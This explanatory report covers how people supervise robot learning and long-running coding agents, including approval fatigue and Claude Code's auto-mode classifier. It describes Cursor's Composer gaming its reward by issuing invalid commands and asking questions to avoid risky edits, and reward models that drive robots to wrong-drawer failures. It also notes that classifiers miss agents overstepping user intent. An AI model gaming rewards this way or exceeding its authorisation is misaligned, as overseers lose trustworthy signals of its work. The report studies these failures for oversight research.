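| Outcome | Robometer's average score | Before training | After training with Robometer | After training on true success |
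|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 27.4% | 31.1% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.61 | 14.1% | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Other failure | about 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.6% | 53.2% |

Success rose, but wrong-drawer failures rose just as much, which a developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed. The same thing happened with RoboReward as the judge. It also happened on a real robot, where the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3% before training.

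The reason is that a judge doesn't have to prefer the wrong drawer to encourage it. Many training methods penalise a policy for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new share of each outcome is proportional to

old share × average of exp(score/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. Suppose β is 0.5 and every attempt gets the average score for its outcome. Successes then rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what happened. Both grow at the expense of attempts that achieve nothing, because both score well above the overall average of 0.32.

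The result was more extreme in a stacking task, where the robot had to put a red cube on a block but could also pick up a similar cube next to it. In one arrangement, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. Luo and colleagues had predicted this before training from the scores of the robot's early attempts. They also correctly predicted that the problem would not occur in two other arrangements.

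### Handing over the takeovers

A reward model can score a robot's behaviour, but it can't help the robot recover when it gets stuck. *UniIntervene* (2026) automates part of that recovery. It estimates how promising the robot's situation is and intervenes when the estimate stops improving for a while. People in the Q-OIL study timed their takeovers in a similar way. The system then searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar failure, finds a good state that followed it, and steers the robot towards a state like that.

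Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, keeps learning when to step in while the robot trains. A program called the scheduler repeatedly gives control to one of three controllers:

- The robot's own policy, which is still learning.
- Trajectory correction, which steers the gripper back to a point on a successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy, a program that estimates where the objects are and combines ready-made movements, such as opening the gripper and trying a grasp again.

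The scheduler learns the value of each choice in each situation. Its reward is the task reward minus small penalties for using assistance and for taking a long time. It also regularly leaves the robot's policy in control for a set number of steps, because otherwise it might keep choosing a reliable helper and fail to detect that the policy had improved. These test periods get longer if the policy makes enough progress several times in a row, and shorter if the policy strays too far from the demonstrated path.

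A person can still take over at any time for safety. Actions from the person, CodePolicy or trajectory correction all go into the demonstration buffer, and the robot's policy learns from them as it would in HIL-SERL.

The researchers tested the system on a real robot arm with five tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. These are the averages, with AutoSERL, another automated method, which relies on a single demonstration:

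| Method | Success after training | Steps under human control during training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

People had almost nothing left to correct, but some form of assistance was still in control for 56% of the steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. The robot needed less help as it trained. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

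The system also depends on good helpers that people have prepared. In the two tasks tested without CodePolicy, the robot never succeeded. CodePolicy needs suitable movements and a way to locate the objects, and the share of steps under human control doesn't include this setup work. The reduction in human control also varies between experiments. In the original UniIntervene experiments, which used a partly different set of tasks, people controlled HIL-SERL's robot for 34% of the steps, rather than 54%.

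A language model can take over more of the teaching. *ESI* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses the next small goal, such as "grasp the red block with the left arm". A vision-language-action model proposes the movements, and the language model accepts or corrects them. The vision-language-action model then trains on the parts that worked. These include its own movements after it regained control, because it had tended to undo the corrections.

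ESI packed objects into a box in 10 of 20 attempts. GPT-6 Astra alone never succeeded, and the robot model π0.5 succeeded 2.67% of the time. Across ten tasks, ESI succeeded 49% of the time. The language model was still supervising during these tests, so they don't show what the robot had learned to do alone. The robot also failed about half the time under this supervision, so an AI teacher like this can't be the only protection against a dangerous mistake.

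### Less teaching, more checking

Supporters of these substitutes argue that most human effort goes into routine help that a machine could give. UniIntervene argues that slow, unproductive practice is the main burden of supervised robot learning, and that people should be needed only for what the automatic helper can't resolve. The Atari experiments are strong evidence that substitution can work for judging behaviour, since five hours of human comparisons supported more than 900 hours of play. For takeovers, the evidence comes from training runs of about half an hour to just over two hours, all on one robot arm.

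The opposing argument is that someone still has to check the substitute, and that its mistakes are harder to notice than the robot's. The wrong-drawer result supports this, because the usual checks showed nothing wrong. Checking against a simulated teacher may not be enough either, given how much the choice of simulated teacher changed the results in the Q-OIL study.

But checking can take much less time than teaching. Luo and colleagues propose running the robot's original policy once, labelling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and comparing the judge's average scores for each group. If wrong-object failures score higher than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. A person can label the attempts from video, and the test takes 120 to 512 of them, compared with 5,040 in a single training run. The test's predictions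 were correct in all nine of their studies, although two were made after training.

In simulation, the researchers could also correct Robometer's scoring without any labels. They put every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, produced new images and had Robometer score those instead. Opening the wrong drawer then didn't raise the score, and wrong-drawer failures stayed close to their original level.

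The test detects only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label. For example, it would not reveal that a robot had learned to scratch the drawer unless a person noticed the scratches and added them to the list. Because the test uses the original policy's attempts, it can also miss tricks that the robot discovers later in training, as happened with the agents in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments. Developers would have to repeat the test during training to catch these, which would take more human time but still much less than judging every attempt.

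Checking recordings is not enough when a mistake could cause harm immediately. UniIntervene acknowledges that people are still needed for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures, and in the UniIntervene++ experiments people took over mainly when the untrained policy got into unsafe states. Training on the ring task took 131 minutes, and a person controlled the robot for 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. If that person had to be ready throughout, they watched for more than two hours to catch a few brief emergencies, and people's attention declines in that kind of job.

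## How do people supervise language-model agents that work for hours?

People can often review a coding agent's work after it finishes, whereas someone supervising a robot has to catch some mistakes as they happen. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use a language model to read files, edit them and run commands. Developers usually keep earlier versions of their files, so they can undo a bad edit the next morning. But an agent might also do something they can't undo, such as deleting a customer database or sending a password to a public website, and neither would show up in the finished code.

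### Steering a task or training the model

In the strictest form of supervision, the user checks every action. Before the agent runs a command, it shows a *permission prompt* and waits for the user to approve or refuse. Users can also interrupt the agent when it goes wrong, correct it in conversation, or review only the finished work.

Most developers mix several ways of supervising agents. For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. The researchers divided supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing code by hand and updating "assets", which are reusable instructions for later tasks.

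None of this changes the language model itself. If a user types "use the date library we already have", the agent reads that as part of the conversation and can follow it for the rest of the task. If the user saves the sentence in an instruction file, the agent can also read it at the start of later tasks. A user's response trains the model only if the developer collects it, turns it into a training signal and updates the network. By contrast, a correction to a HIL-SERL robot goes into the data that trains its policy.

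### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours.

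The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it handled uncertainty about how long tasks take humans. But if those human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3. A horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

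A time horizon also doesn't show how long an agent runs, since the agent may work much faster than a person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier.

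More recent figures from OpenAI suggest much heavier use, at least by some people. According to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), 25.6% of sampled Codex users had delegated at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated these times, so they are rough. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work per day, equivalent to at least two and a half agents running around the clock.

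Nobody can approve all of this step by step. Suppose an agent asks for permission every two minutes and the user needs 15 seconds to read each request. A ten-minute job produces only five prompts, but an eight-hour run produces 240, which take an hour to read and interrupt the user all day. With four agents, a prompt arrives every 30 seconds, and reading them takes half the user's time. If the user goes to bed, each agent stops at its next prompt and waits until morning.

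Prompts also get harder to judge as the task gets longer, because whether a command makes sense may depend on hours of work the user hasn't followed. This is consistent with Anthropic's data on other companies' agents, in which people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones.

Agents still often need human help on long tasks, so someone has to be available, even if they don't have to watch. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help.

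### How supervision changes with experience

New Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions this rises to more than 40%. Interruptions become more common too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

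Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check actions beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users catch more of the important mistakes. People who reach 750 sessions may also have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start. According to Claude's classification, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

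Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification, much as robot-gated systems call for help. It asked more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic admits that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments.

The best independent data comes from *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers. Again, people intervened mostly to keep the agent doing what they had asked. About 65% said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% said they did so to stop a risky or destructive command.

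How much autonomy an agent got depended far more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained 2.1%. The data are developers' own descriptions of their habits, and the researchers discarded more than half of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly.

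Half of the developers said both that agents reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding. Understanding code they hadn't written was the most demanding activity. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports similar complaints from people who run several fast agents at once.

### What a 97% approval rate can't show

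Anthropic uses *approval fatigue* to mean that people see so many approval prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% by August 2026 according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate could mean that the user isn't paying attention or that most requests were fine. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad. A user who reads every request and refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of them. Someone who refuses 30 at random without reading any has the same approval rate, but lets about 29 of the bad requests through.

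Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. This shows that they are willing to say no, but not that they neglect permission prompts, since a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted. Users' changes to their settings are better evidence that prompts annoy them. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer), and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

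Researchers can only tell inattention from justified approval if they know which requests are bad. They could plant a dangerous request at a random point in a person's own work and compare how often people refuse it with how often they refuse similar but safe requests. Afterwards they could show the dangerous request again on its own and ask whether it is dangerous. Someone who recognises the danger only the second time probably wasn't paying attention the first time, while someone who misses it both times may not understand the request. Varying the number of prompts before the dangerous one would show whether attention declines.

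Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The drop looks like approval fatigue and resembles the vigilance decrement, though the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers. Fatigue within the session can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have been clicking through out of habit or not recognising the danger. The test doesn't show which, and Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands.

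The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer does, since the code wasn't theirs and a mistake wouldn't affect them. The rate for people protecting their own work is probably higher than 13.6%, but nobody has shown how much higher. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that a 97% approval rate reflects careful reading.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that developers who review an agent's code carefully aren't more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either, since developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), even after the researchers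 allowed for how much they used agents.

Developers who inspected *diffs*, which are line-by-line lists of changes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to check, or because careful people are more likely to inspect diffs.

### A classifier in place of the approver

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have used *auto mode*, in which a program, rather than the user, approves actions. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check. A language-model classifier checks everything else. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row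 or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic left those out so that the agent couldn't use them to influence the classifier's approval decisions.

In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. The testers caught only six of those it missed, so having them check everything as well would have raised the total to 943, though careful experts might have caught many more.

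Auto mode did worse on real cases. In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the classifier on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17%, though with so few examples the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

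Anthropic says that auto mode improves on having no checks, but could be worse than manual approval for someone who carefully reads every request. It also compared sessions that its safety system had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each, so the mode itself may not explain the difference.

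Some companies now let agents work overnight. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents in auto mode, and people review their finished code changes in the morning. Other users supervise more closely when the stakes are higher. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when necessary, but returns to reviewing each step when the work affects other teams.

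### A new model every five hours

The company behind the code editor Cursor goes further and trains its coding model, Composer, on how people respond to it in everyday use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. People use the current version of Composer, and software records how they respond.
2. The company turns billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from these sessions into reward signals.
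3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse.
5. If it passes, it replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the responses are most useful for training the version that produced them. Training on older sessions makes the model more likely to push some behaviour past the point where it helps. Individual responses are also noisy, so each update needs a very large number of them.

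Jackson and colleagues tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With real-time training, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but a company that can update its model several times a day may be able to accumulate them.

Users of such a system teach the model when they keep an edit, delete it or complain, though many probably don't think of this as teaching. They don't have to press a reward button or label anything, so the method adds almost no work for them, but the company has to guess what each reaction means.

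### Learning to avoid the score

Composer twice learned to increase its reward without improving its work. In one case, the company initially discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad examples.

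The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could lower its score by making a risky edit but not by asking a question. It began asking clarifying questions to put off difficult edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Each question might have looked reasonable by itself, since a good assistant should ask when a request is unclear. The company noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

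Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because people trying to get something done will notice that it isn't working. That is true of a model that stops editing code, but much less so of code that appears to work and contains a security hole. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a hidden fault can take months to surface. Until then, the edit stays in the code and counts in the model's favour.

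The main risk of training on acceptance is that the model learns to produce what users accept, whether or not it is correct. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% often encountered output that was plausible but wrong. If users accept such code without noticing the problems, training can make it more common. Two of the three gains the company reports, more edits kept and fewer complaints, also depend on what users notice, so they can't rule this out. Independent tests of the code's correctness would be a better check.

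Longer tasks will make feedback rarer. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to come back to the user only every few hours, but expect each piece of feedback to be more informative because the user will be judging a complete result. However, credit assignment gets harder, since one complaint about four hours of work doesn't show which of several hundred actions caused the problem.
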